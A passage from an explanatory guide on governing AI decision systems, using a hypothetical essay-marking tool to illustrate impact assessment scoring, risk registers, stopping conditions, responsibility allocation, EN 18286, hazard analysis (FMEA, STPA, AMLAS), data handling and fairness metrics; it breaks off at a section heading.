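| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | The model is secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | The mark affects access to further education |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | The effects of a wrong mark can last for years |
| Data | 55 | 27 | The essays are unstructured personal data |
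| **Total** | **169** | **93** | |

At the start of design, the board has planned measures worth 50 mitigation points. This is below the 61.6 needed to reduce the current score, which stays at 93. That is 55 per cent of 169 and puts the tool in Level III. Before launch, the board adds an audit trail, a better appeals process and data quality checks, which raise the mitigation score to 62. The current score falls to 0.85 × 93, or about 79, which is 47 per cent of 169 and puts the tool in Level II.

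The board gets the whole 15 per cent reduction with 62 mitigation points, but would have had none with 61. Any raw score from 87 to 99 would fall from Level III to Level II in the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that at Levels III and IV the process must have specific points for human involvement, and a human must make the final decision. By improving its audit trail and its appeals, the board would therefore no longer be required to have an examiner decide each mark. An audit trail helps people trace wrong marks afterwards but doesn't stop the tool from giving them.

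A second problem is that adding the areas together lets good data and a simple algorithm offset severe consequences. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent, which is only Level II, though few real systems would score so unevenly. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a different method, written as advice for EU-funded researchers and not as official guidance on the Act. As Rijo (2026) describes it in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without using numbers or averaging across rights. A serious threat to a pupil's right to education would then remain visible however well the board protected privacy. However, two assessors can more easily disagree about "high" than about a sum, and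 they have no formula for deciding which safeguards follow.

### What happened when governments used these assessments

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, and systems that already existed had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's framework to Canadian law. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government team that maintains the questionnaire calls it a work in progress. An early version had about 60 questions, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The current one has 106, so scores from different versions are hard to compare.

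It is also hard to tell how many systems should have an assessment by now. Canada's public register of government AI, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems, but it isn't limited to those that make or support decisions about people.

The Government of the Netherlands (2024) piloted a similar assessment of algorithms and human rights in several public bodies, and the pilots point to some practical obstacles to doing such assessments well. Its report recommended more consistent terms, a clearer division of labour between this assessment and others, and more sharing of knowledge, especially where several municipalities use the same algorithm, since each would otherwise have to discover the same problems for itself.

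Timing is a weakness of government impact assessments generally. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review that is not specific to AI, found several studies in which officials did the assessment after the key policy decisions. Some health assessments finished too late for their findings to reach the decision-makers. The review also found that governments seldom publish their assessments in full. In Canada, GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication and peer review among the challenges. Amendments in 2023 then required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch.

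Anyone can now download these assessments. For example, the Open Government Portal has one, in both human-readable and machine-readable formats, for a system that helps immigration officers assess applications to extend study permits. Public access in Canada is therefore better than one would expect from the Scottish review, although an assessment published before launch still appears after the department has built the system.

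### Does self-assessment invite low scores?

The people who complete the questionnaire usually want the project to go ahead, and a lower score means fewer duties. A team can lower its score without lying by choosing "moderate" over "high" whenever the answer is debatable. Canada makes the problem worse by instructing teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which makes the system look safer on risk questions.

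The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload, completed with an earlier version of the questionnaire, gave a raw score of 30 and placed the system in Level I. At that level, the department did not need peer review or have to notify the people affected. An older edition of the scoring from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had a maximum of 126, and on that scale 30 points is 24 per cent, just inside Level I. The score may be fair, but a team this close to the next level has a good reason to avoid finding a few more points.

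Publishing a team's answers is the first defence against implausible ones, because the team has more to lose when it knows that journalists, rivals and claimants can read them. But readers can challenge only what they can see, and official disclosures tend to omit the people around the system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's AI register and found that they described technical capabilities but left out staff discretion, training and the handling of uncertainty. The study covered the register and not the impact assessments, which ask for much more detail, so its finding raises a concern about disclosure but does not prove that the assessments have the same gaps.

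Peer review should work better, because an expert can ask for the evidence behind an answer. Under the Government of Canada's (2025) guide, reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents for technical soundness and ethical considerations. But if a low score exempts a system from review, nobody reviews the scores most likely to be too low.

Consultation can correct a team that honestly underestimates a harm, since pupils may know about problems that engineers would not think of. But Canada's formula gives it little weight. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, collect at least 62 of the other 67 points and still receive the 15 per cent reduction.

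The objection is therefore strongest for systems that score low, and weaker for those that score high enough to attract outside experts. A department could produce too low a score without cheating, if its team was hurried or inexperienced. The examination board could protect itself with little effort by assuming the worst answer to each question until the real answer is known, and by having someone outside the project check the score, whatever its level. Even honest scoring has limits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising work by Metcalf and colleagues, points out that a measured impact is only a proxy for the harm itself. The board's serious-error rate, for example, counts wrong marks but not the college places that pupils lose because of them. The institute also argues that an outside body must be able to compel changes.

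### Opening the risk register

The risk register turns the assessment's list of worries into tasks. Levene and colleagues include predictions and recommendations in the register as well as decisions. If the board accepts a risk, the register should therefore also give the reason.

Dash and colleagues describe guidance that separates three jobs which teams often run together. The team first identifies a risk and its source, then analyses how likely and how serious it is, and then compares the result with the level of risk the organisation has said it will tolerate. The board's first entries might look like this:

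| Risk | People most exposed | First judgement | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner misses the last page | Pupils who write long essays | Possible, and severe for each pupil | Count the pages before and after scanning |
| The tool marks second-language pupils too low | About 10,000 pupils a year | Unknown, so treat as likely and severe | Collect enough of their essays to measure the error rate separately |
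| Examiners accept proposed marks unread | All pupils | Likely close to results day | Try the screen with examiners working to a deadline |
| Pupils learn phrases that raise the mark | Pupils who don't know the trick | Possible, and more likely each year | Ask teachers to try to fool a prototype |

Each entry also needs an owner and a date for the next review. These are rough judgements, because nobody has designed the tool yet. Once there is a design, a hazard analysis can trace how each harm might come about.

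### Setting conditions for stopping

The board should write down what would make it stop before it spends much money. After two years of work, the same managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The essay tool might have these conditions:

- The board will not start if its present marking already has fewer than 2 per cent serious errors and it can meet the results date without the tool.
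- It will not start if examiners working separately often differ by more than 3 marks on the same essay. The marking scheme would then be the real problem, and the tool would learn from unreliable marks.
- It will stop if the company cannot lawfully obtain enough handwritten essays from each of the groups on the list.
- It will stop if a prototype cannot get below 2 per cent serious errors for every one of those groups.

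The last condition is stricter than the original specification. If the tool made serious errors on 6 per cent of the 10,000 second-language essays (600) and 1.5 per cent of the other 90,000 (1,350), it would get 1,950 essays badly wrong and still meet the overall limit.

The board could reject only part of the project. It could keep human marking for pupils who dictate their essays, since the Canadian questionnaire includes a question about whether any groups should be excluded from the system. It could also limit the tool to practice examinations, where a wrong mark does a pupil much less harm. If it decides to build nothing, it should keep the assessment and record which condition failed, so that the next manager who proposes the system knows what would have to change first.

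## Assigning responsibility and setting decision points

A stopping condition has no effect unless someone has the authority to apply it. Suppose a test shows that the essay tool makes serious errors on 3 per cent of second-language essays. If nobody has the job of comparing that figure with the 2 per cent limit, the project will probably carry on. The organisation must therefore name who holds each kind of authority and set when they must use it. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to name these people. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces Article 17 of the AI Act in a guide for companies. The article lists thirteen things that a quality management system must include, and one is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff for everything on the list.

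### Who owns, checks and accepts the risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a useful division of authority. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. The code concerns large-scale risks from the most capable models, so it does not cover the company that makes the essay tool. The company and the examination board could still adapt the division like this:

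| Responsibility | Work | At the company | At the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Run the system and manage its risks from day to day | Product manager | Head of marking |
| Support and monitoring | Keep the risk register and chase overdue actions | Risk manager | Data protection officer |
| Assurance | Test the system and check the records independently | Test lead | Senior examiner from outside the marking department |
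| Oversight | Accept the remaining risk or refuse it | Managing director | Chief executive |

Some risk will always remain. If the tool makes serious errors on 1.5 per cent of 100,000 essays, 1,500 pupils a year will get a badly wrong mark, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. The product manager is a poor choice, because someone whose success depends on the launch will tend to see the number as small. The person who accepts the risk should be senior enough to give up the revenue, and should sign a statement that includes the figure of 1,500, because one that says only "Residual risk: low" is much too easy to sign.

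More people should be able to stop the tool than to approve it. For example, the test lead could block a release, and only the managing director could overrule the block, in writing and with reasons. In results week, the head of marking should be able to switch the tool off without calling the company first.

The code also requires providers to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. A test lead who has to ask the product manager to pay for double-marked essays is not independent, even if the organisation chart shows the role as independent.

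### Five decision points for the essay tool

A decision point is a planned moment when a named person must approve, change or stop the project on stated evidence. The tool could have five:

| Decision | Evidence | Who decides | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the idea | Purpose, impact assessment, error rate of the present marking | Board's chief executive | A condition for not starting applies, or nobody will own the system |
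| Approve the data | Number of essays from each group, permission to use them, how often two examiners agreed | Company's managing director | Too few handwritten essays from one group, unclear permission or unreliable marks |
| Approve a pilot | Serious-error rate for each group on essays kept out of training, and a plan for the pilot | Managing director and chief executive | Any group at 2 per cent or more, or a pupil's real mark would depend on the tool |
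| Approve release | Pilot results, test lead's report, remaining risks, complaints route, fallback | Managing director for sale, chief executive for use | The tool misses the limit in real conditions, or examiners accept its marks unread |
| Approve a change | Description of the change, and the release tests repeated on the old and new versions | Managing director, plus the chief executive if marks could change | Any group does worse than the limit allows |

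The data should have their own decision point because mistakes in them take a lot of work to undo. If the company trains a model on 50,000 essays and then discovers that few came from second-language pupils, it has to collect and mark new essays and train the model again.

In the pilot, the tool marks a real examination alongside the examiners, and only the examiners' marks count. This protects pupils, but because the examiners never see the tool's marks, the pilot can't show whether they would accept those marks without checking them. To test this, the board could give a separate group of examiners copies of the essays with the tool's proposed marks, some deliberately wrong, and a deadline like the one in results week.

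Release involves two decisions. The company decides whether the tool is fit for sale with its stated limits, and the board decides whether it suits this examination.

Decision-makers under pressure often approve a system subject to further work. That is reasonable if each condition has an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as switching the tool off on 1 May unless the company has fixed the scanner. Otherwise, people tend to forget the conditions after launch.

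AESIA distinguishes between substantial, non-substantial and predefined changes. Its non-binding guide calls for records showing that the system has passed verification and validation again after every change. A substantial change may also require the provider to repeat all or part of the conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements.

The limit for each group applies to changes too. If retraining cuts serious errors overall but raises the rate on second-language essays from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, the managing director should refuse the new version.

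### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286:2026, published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is the European standard for the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act. It mainly organises procedures, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything". But it does give providers something more definite to work from than the thirteen items in Article 17.

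According to its contents list, the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has the provider work out which legal requirements apply, then write a compliance strategy and set the system's scope. Management adopts a quality policy, assigns roles and supplies competent staff. Other clauses cover the work on each product, including its life cycle stages, design, verification and validation, data and documentation. The provider also has to manage its suppliers, control changes, monitor the product after release, report serious incidents and review whether the whole arrangement works. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the catalogue page for the British edition, lists the same subjects for the published version.

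The essay company would most naturally attach the two tables above to the clauses on roles and on verification and validation. The standard would not establish that 2 per cent is the right limit.

### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 examines whether an organisation governs its AI work responsibly, while an auditor using EN 18286 examines whether the provider's procedures keep each system in a defined set compliant with the Act. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the two standards in *EN 18286*, a set of slides from the British standards body BSI. They find that the standards overlap heavily in leadership, planning, resources and improvement, so a company that already has ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work. EN 18286 adds requirements for each system, a legal compliance strategy, communication with authorities and serious incident reporting. BSI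 has an interest in finding a gap because it sells certification, but *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also concludes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the Act.

The standards also differ in how much a company can leave out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that an organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification lists every control in the standard's Annex A and justifies including or excluding each one. A provider of a high-risk system cannot exclude anything on the list in Article 17.

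In ordinary quality management, quality means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. Naderi and colleagues point out that EN 18286 defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A tool that returned every mark overnight might please a board, but it would lack quality in this sense if it broke the Act's rules on bias.

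*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) overstates the contrast between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 by saying that the first manages risk to the organisation and the second manages risk to people outside it. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how a system affects people.

### The standard's legal status

Sources conflict over whether EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, mostly because they date from different months. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC still expected the Commission to cite it "later in 2026" (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026), and the BSI slides listed it as uncited. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, the citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), published on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the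 Commission's announcement to 19 October. Both later sources report the citation, so EN 18286 now gives providers who follow it a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers. Citations can carry restrictions, so providers should read the decision before relying on the presumption.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before citing it. The presumption is still limited, because EN 18286 is about Article 17. The essay company could follow every clause and still have to show that its marks are accurate enough under Article 15. Separate standards will cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the BSI slides listed all of these as drafts in July.

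One of the slides also wrongly states that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. AESIA describes two routes, self-assessment by the provider and assessment by an outside body, and the type of system determines which applies. Education systems take the self-assessment route, so the company's own release decision may be the last check before the tool reaches the board.

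### Internal audit

A tester examines the tool, while an internal auditor checks whether people followed the procedure. The auditor might pick last year's release, ask for the test report and confirm that it predates the managing director's signature.

Much current thinking goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a five-stage procedure for auditing an AI system before release. In scoping, auditors review the system's purpose and possible social impact. In mapping, they work out who built what and interview those people. They then collect the project's documents, including records of the data and the model, and test the system for the harms they have identified. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the organisation's stated principles and agree a plan for fixing the problems.

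Internal auditors can see training data and abandoned versions of a system that a company may never show to outside auditors. But they also depend on the company for their salaries, a conflict that Raji and colleagues acknowledged. They illustrated their audit procedure with invented cases, including a photo booth triggered by smiles, so their paper shows how an audit could work but does not measure how much harm it prevents.

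Since then, voluntary audits have become more structured. The Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany produced a catalogue of questions for assessing AI systems. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the questions cover six areas, including fairness, reliability and data protection, and the answers serve as evidence for an argument that the system is trustworthy. ISO/IEC 42001 made internal audits a condition of certification, and Article 17 made documented procedures a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. An auditor in 2026 can compare a project with a statute and a published standard as well as the company's own principles, which were mostly what auditors had to rely on in 2020.

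### Three ways the arrangement fails

**Reviewers report to the product team.** Suppose the test lead finds serious errors on 2.6 per cent of second-language essays, and the product manager suggests repeating the test with cleaner scans. If that manager also decides the test lead's pay, the report will probably include only the second result. The test lead should report to the managing director, and the company should keep the result of every test, including those it later repeats.

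**Approval comes after someone has promised the launch.** If the board tells schools in January that results will arrive a week early, the release decision in June is largely a formality. To refuse, the board would have to publicly retract its promise and find hundreds of examiners. It can avoid this by making the contract and the announcement depend on approval, and by keeping its examiners booked until the release is approved. Decision points that have never delayed or changed anything are a warning sign.

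**Supplier and user may each rely on a safeguard that the other has not provided.** The company may assume that examiners will catch bad marks, while the board assumes that the company has tested the tool well enough for examiners to work quickly. Article 17 does little to prevent this because it binds the provider but, as AESIA notes, sets no requirements for the deployer. AESIA advises deployers who take part in development to follow the provider's measures too. That advice would apply to a board that supplies essays and defines a serious error. The contract should name one person on each side for every shared task, such as investigating a complaint, and set a deadline for reporting faults.

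### The cost for small organisations

Article 17 lets providers scale their quality management systems to their size, but they must still meet the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. The European Parliament and Council of the EU introduced simpler documentation for smaller companies in 2026, which also helps, though paperwork may be a modest part of the cost of compliance.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a company of eight people spends 20 working days writing its procedures. Five decision meetings, each taking half a day from three people, add 7.5 days, and an outside reviewer adds 8. The company also needs 2,000 test essays, each marked by two examiners who take ten minutes per essay, which adds about 667 hours, or 95 seven-hour days. Halving the time spent writing procedures would save 10 of the roughly 130 days.

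The company could save more by sharing evidence with the board, which already needs double-marked essays to measure its current error rate. The company can test the tool on the same essays if it keeps them out of training. Using fewer essays would be a poor way to save, because a small company's tool needs as much evidence as a large company's to support the same claim about its error rate.

Independent review is harder to scale down to a small company. In a company of eight, the managing director may also be the product manager, and the tester may sit at the next desk. The company could hire a statistician for a few days before the pilot and the release, or exchange reviewers with another small firm. If the managing director has to fill two roles, the outside reviewer should be able to block a release and should send their report directly to the board.

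Companies whose products are not high-risk can be more selective about which clauses of EN 18286 they adopt. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 47 per cent of the clauses work for these companies as written and 37 per cent work with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent lose their purpose without the legal duties behind them. The maker of a spelling game, for example, could adopt the clauses on roles, testing and changes, and omit the compliance strategy.

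## Turning hazards into requirements for data and models

A risk register for the essay tool can list a harm such as low marks for second-language pupils, but engineers can't build or test anything from that entry alone. Hazard analysis identifies the ways the harm could happen, so that engineers can write a requirement for the system, the model or the data to address each one. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a wrong mark that will reach the pupil unless somebody notices it.

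### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace it to military technology of the 1940s. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) sets out the usual procedure. For each failure, the analyst records the effect, the cause and any control that might reveal it. The analyst then gives scores from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), likelihood of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), and multiplies them to get a risk priority number:

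RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

If the scanner misses the last page of an essay, the board might score the error 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 48. The detection score is low because a page count would catch the error. A failing mark for a strong but unconventional essay might score 9, 4 and 8, which multiply to 288. Its detection score is higher because the mark looks like any other failing mark.

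The ranking is rough. A failure scored 10, 2 and 2 has a product of 40, while one scored 4, 4 and 4 has a product of 64, even if the first means a lost college place and the second a late results email. The board should therefore review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that FMEA focuses on individual components and functions, so it tends to miss harm that arises when every part works as designed. For example, a pupil can get a badly wrong mark even when the model meets its stated accuracy, the screen displays the mark correctly and the examiner confirms it in the allotted time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) widens FMEA to include human causes, such as unclear escalation paths and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). This helps,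 but the analyst still has to think of each cause.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, treats accidents as failures of control. For the essay tool, it could go like this:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A pupil could lose a college place, and the hazard is that the system releases a failing mark for a strong essay. The analyst turns the hazard round into a constraint: the system must not release such a mark.
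2. **Draw who controls what.** An examiner controls the released mark by confirming or changing the tool's proposal. The examiner's decision depends on feedback, here the essay and the proposed mark, and on a belief about how reliable the tool is.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks what happens if each action is missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. One unsafe action is confirming a failing mark before reading to the end.
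4. **Explain why they might happen.** Perhaps examiners never learn which of their past confirmations were wrong, so they come to trust the tool too much.
5. **Write requirements.** The screen must ask for the examiner's own mark before it shows the tool's.

Engineers can test that last requirement directly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) also describes STPA requirements that a team can write in testable terms, such as timing limits and confirmation steps.

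*Beyond the ML Model* applied both FMEA and STPA to the development and use of text-to-image systems. For the preparation of training data, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words or words used by particular social groups. Only STPA showed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The study illustrates how the methods differ, but it is weaker evidence of how much they differ, because it covers one case and the same person led both analyses.

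STPA has its own gaps. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, so it gives little help in deciding which of fifty unsafe actions to fix first. It can also miss anyone the analyst leaves off the diagram, such as a teacher who coaches pupils to please the tool. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adds that it is labour-intensive and needs experts. In *Beyond the ML Model*, though, each analysis of one part of the process took only 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops beforehand. The board could reasonably use both methods, with FMEA for the scanner, database and model, and STPA for the people around them.

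### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) applies the results of hazard analysis to model development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last stage.

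| Stage | Work | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model | Safety requirements for the machine learning component |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable properties of the model, and check that the translation keeps their intent | Model requirements for performance and robustness, and results of the check |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and results of the checks |
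| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on data its developers have not seen | Verification results, and a record justifying the data and tests |
| 6. Deployment | Check the model inside the real system and plan its monitoring | A log of assumptions, a report on the hardware and software, and an integration test plan and results |

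Every stage also produces one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Teams can go back a stage when a result requires it. The paperwork is considerable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, reports 34 items of evidence.

Stage 2 is probably the hardest. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car that has to recognise stop signs. The system requirements are that the detector finds a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames, reports nonexistent signs in under 1 per cent of frames, and locates signs to within 1.2 metres. They turn all three into a single requirement, a score of at least 0.90 on a metric called mean average precision. But a single score can hide a poor balance between missed signs and false alarms, and the 2021 guidance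 warned against relying too much on one measure. The essay company would do better to keep a separate limit for each kind of error.

The method mainly suits models trained before release on labelled examples, such as marked essays. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, but Paterson and colleagues exclude generative AI from their main focus. They report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These cases show that teams can follow the method, but not that it reduces accidents. During deployment, users of one tool for diagnosing prostate cancer found that it could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had missed this hazard in its original analysis and had to revisit that analysis.

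### From a failing mark to four requirements

Suppose a pupil answers an exam question with a satirical dialogue. Two examiners would agree on 16 out of 20, but the tool gives it 7, below the pass mark of 10. As with second-language pupils, the overall limit on serious errors does little to protect pupils like this one. If 3,000 of the year's 100,000 essays are both strong (worth at least 14) and unconventional, the tool could fail half of them and still meet the limit.

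The board therefore needs requirements for these essays in particular. It could sort them into four types: dialogues and stories, satire, arguments that hold back their conclusion, and essays in dialect.

| Level | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| System | After all human checks, fewer than 0.5 per cent of strong, unconventional essays receive a failing mark | Trial with the tool, the real screen and working examiners |
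| Model | Serious errors on fewer than 2 per cent of these essays, for each of the four types | Test on essays hidden from the developers |
| Data | At least 500 strong essays of each type for development, handwritten in examination conditions and marked by two examiners | Count the essays and inspect the marking records |
| Fallback | An examiner who cannot see the tool's mark reads every essay that the tool would fail | Search the logs for failing marks without an independent human mark |

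The numbers are invented, but they have to be consistent with each other. A 2 per cent error rate on 3,000 essays is 60 essays, and at worst all 60 get failing marks. The system limit allows 15 pupils to be wrongly failed. If examiners working independently also fail one in ten of the 60, 6 pupils are wrongly failed and the system meets its limit. If the examiners see the tool's mark first and accept it half the time, 30 pupils are wrongly failed and the system exceeds its limit with the same model. The board should measure the examiners' error rate in the trial, because an essay that the model marks wrongly may also be hard for a tired examiner to mark.

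The data requirement affects how the company collects essays. A random sample of 50,000 would contain about 1,500 strong, unconventional ones, or 375 of each type if the types were equally common, so the company would have to look for more. Besides searching essays with high marks, it should have examiners reread a sample of old failures, because earlier examiners may have wrongly failed some of the essays it needs.

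### Designing the fallback

Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver when the light is too poor for its pedestrian detector. An examiner has much more time to take over than a driver, but the board must still decide what triggers the handover, what the examiner sees and what happens when there are too many essays.

A model's confidence alone is a weak trigger for referral, since the model can give a wrong mark with high confidence when an essay is unlike any in its training data. A failing mark is a safer trigger because it works however high the model's confidence is. The board could also refer essays that are unusual or marked with low confidence. This might catch a dialogue that deserves 16 and gets 11, which is a serious error even though the pupil passes.

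*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on the software development lifecycle, includes fixed rules and simpler models among the possible fallbacks. Neither is likely to recognise good satire, so the fallback here needs to be an examiner. If the tool fails 12,000 essays and each takes ten minutes to read, the board needs 2,000 hours of examiners' time. It should also decide in advance to delay the affected results if the examiners fall behind. Otherwise, someone may release the tool's marks the day before results are due, without an examiner having read the essays.

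### The data tasks in ISO/IEC 5338

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 5338 requires the company to acquire and label data, analyse their quality, record their provenance, and prepare and protect them.

Developers can get data from an existing store, from a process already in operation, or from one staged to produce it. The essay company could use the board's archive and also pay pupils to write unconventional essays under examination conditions. It should stop using essays marked under an old scheme, because the model would learn an outdated standard from them.

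Labelling here means attaching to each essay the mark that the model should learn to give it. The standard calls for labellers who know the subject and are trained in the labelling software, and for review of their work where the risk justifies it. How they settle disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when the labels came from three specialists who resolved their differences instead of taking a majority vote. The board's two examiners should likewise discuss an essay they disagree on instead of averaging, say, a 6 and a 16.

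For data quality, AMLAS gives a more usable checklist than the standard: relevance to the real setting, completeness across the conditions the system will meet, accuracy of the data and labels, and balance between groups. Hawkins and colleagues describe a kidney failure model whose training data were 93.6 per cent male, although doctors would use it for women too. Covering every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. In another of their examples, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. A team should look for gaps and explain why any that remain are acceptable.

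Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what people and software did to it. If the company discovers that one school's essays have the wrong marks, it can use this record to find every model trained on them. Dataset documentation gives outsiders the same history.

Data preparation includes cleaning, converting and filtering. The standard mentions outliers, or unusual cases, among the data that a team may sometimes remove. Removing them could be a serious mistake for this tool, because a filter that discards odd essays might delete the satire and dialogues the company worked to collect. The company should test its preparation software and have an examiner read a sample of what the software removes.

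The company has to protect the places where it stores and processes the essays, as well as the finished tool. Removing names isn't enough, since a pupil may write about a parent's illness in recognisable handwriting. The company also has to stop anyone from planting false examples, such as bad essays that all contain the same phrase and have high marks.

### Keeping the datasets apart

Separate essays must be used to train a model, choose between candidates and judge the final one, because a model may score well on an essay it has memorised. AMLAS groups the training and model-selection data as "development data", keeps separate data for the developers' internal tests, and adds a verification set that the developers never see.

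Hawkins and colleagues want the verification set hidden so that developers have to fix the whole class of failure. If developers saw that the tool failed 20 satirical essays and added those essays to the training data, the next version might get all 20 right and still fail other satires.

Information that passes from the test data into development is called leakage. It can happen without any dishonesty, for example if:

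- the archive contains two scans of the same essay, and one lands in each set
- essays by one teacher's class, all built on the same template, appear in both sets
- the team tries 40 versions of the model on the final test and keeps the best

Leakage usually produces a score that is too high and falls on new data. The tool might agree with examiners on 97 per cent of the test essays but only 85 per cent of essays from schools new to it. A score well above the rate at which two examiners agree with each other is also suspicious. A drop doesn't prove leakage, because verification sets deliberately contain difficult cases and new schools may differ in other ways. The company can investigate by removing near-duplicates, putting each school's essays entirely in one set, retraining the model and testing it on a fresh sample of ordinary essays. If the high score then disappears, leakage was probably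 inflating it.

### When a requirement resists specification

It is reasonable to ask that the tool mark fairly, but no test fully captures fair marking. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what engineers can write down. The gap widens when a model takes over a judgement from an accountable person, who could apply unstated standards. Alenezi cites research that found no agreed definition or scale for fairness in machine learning requirements.

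Even a sensible metric can fail to detect an obvious injustice. For example, two groups of 10,000 pupils could each have 150 serious marking errors, a rate of 1.5 per cent, with all the wrong marks too low in one group and too high in the other.

One response is to replace the single word with several measurable conditions. Alenezi defines a specification as a set of evaluation data *D*, some metrics *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and a threshold *τ* for each metric. A version *c* of the system, including its code, data and model, is acceptable only if its behaviour *B(c)* passes every threshold:

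*m*ⱼ(*B(c)*, *D*) meets *τ*ⱼ for every *j*

One metric for the essay tool could be the serious-error rate in each group. Another could be the difference between errors that score essays too low and those that score them too high, which would expose the injustice in the example. The board can add a metric whenever a complaint reveals something it had overlooked, and rerun all the metrics on each new version.

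This makes the requirement testable, but it builds in the judgement of whoever marked the evaluation essays. If examiners undervalue dialect, a tool that copies them will pass every test. Discussion between two examiners who share the prejudice won't remove it, so the board should ask teachers and writers who know the dialect to help set the marks. They may still disagree. Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA developed around technologies such as aircraft, where people broadly agree on what is unsafe, whereas many AI harms are contested.

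The metrics won't capture everything people mean by fairness. AMLAS requires the team to justify how it translated each system requirement into model requirements, and to deal elsewhere in the system with anything the model requirements leave out. For the essay tool, that means an appeal to an examiner who can change a mark for reasons that aren't in the specification.

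## Testing and validating before release

Once the requirements contain numbers, the company must check whether the essay tool meets them, and the board must check whether the tool works in a real examination. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the technical specification on testing AI published in November 2025, helps with both. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software testing standards to AI and requires testers to follow that series' processes and documentation rules.

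### Planning the tests

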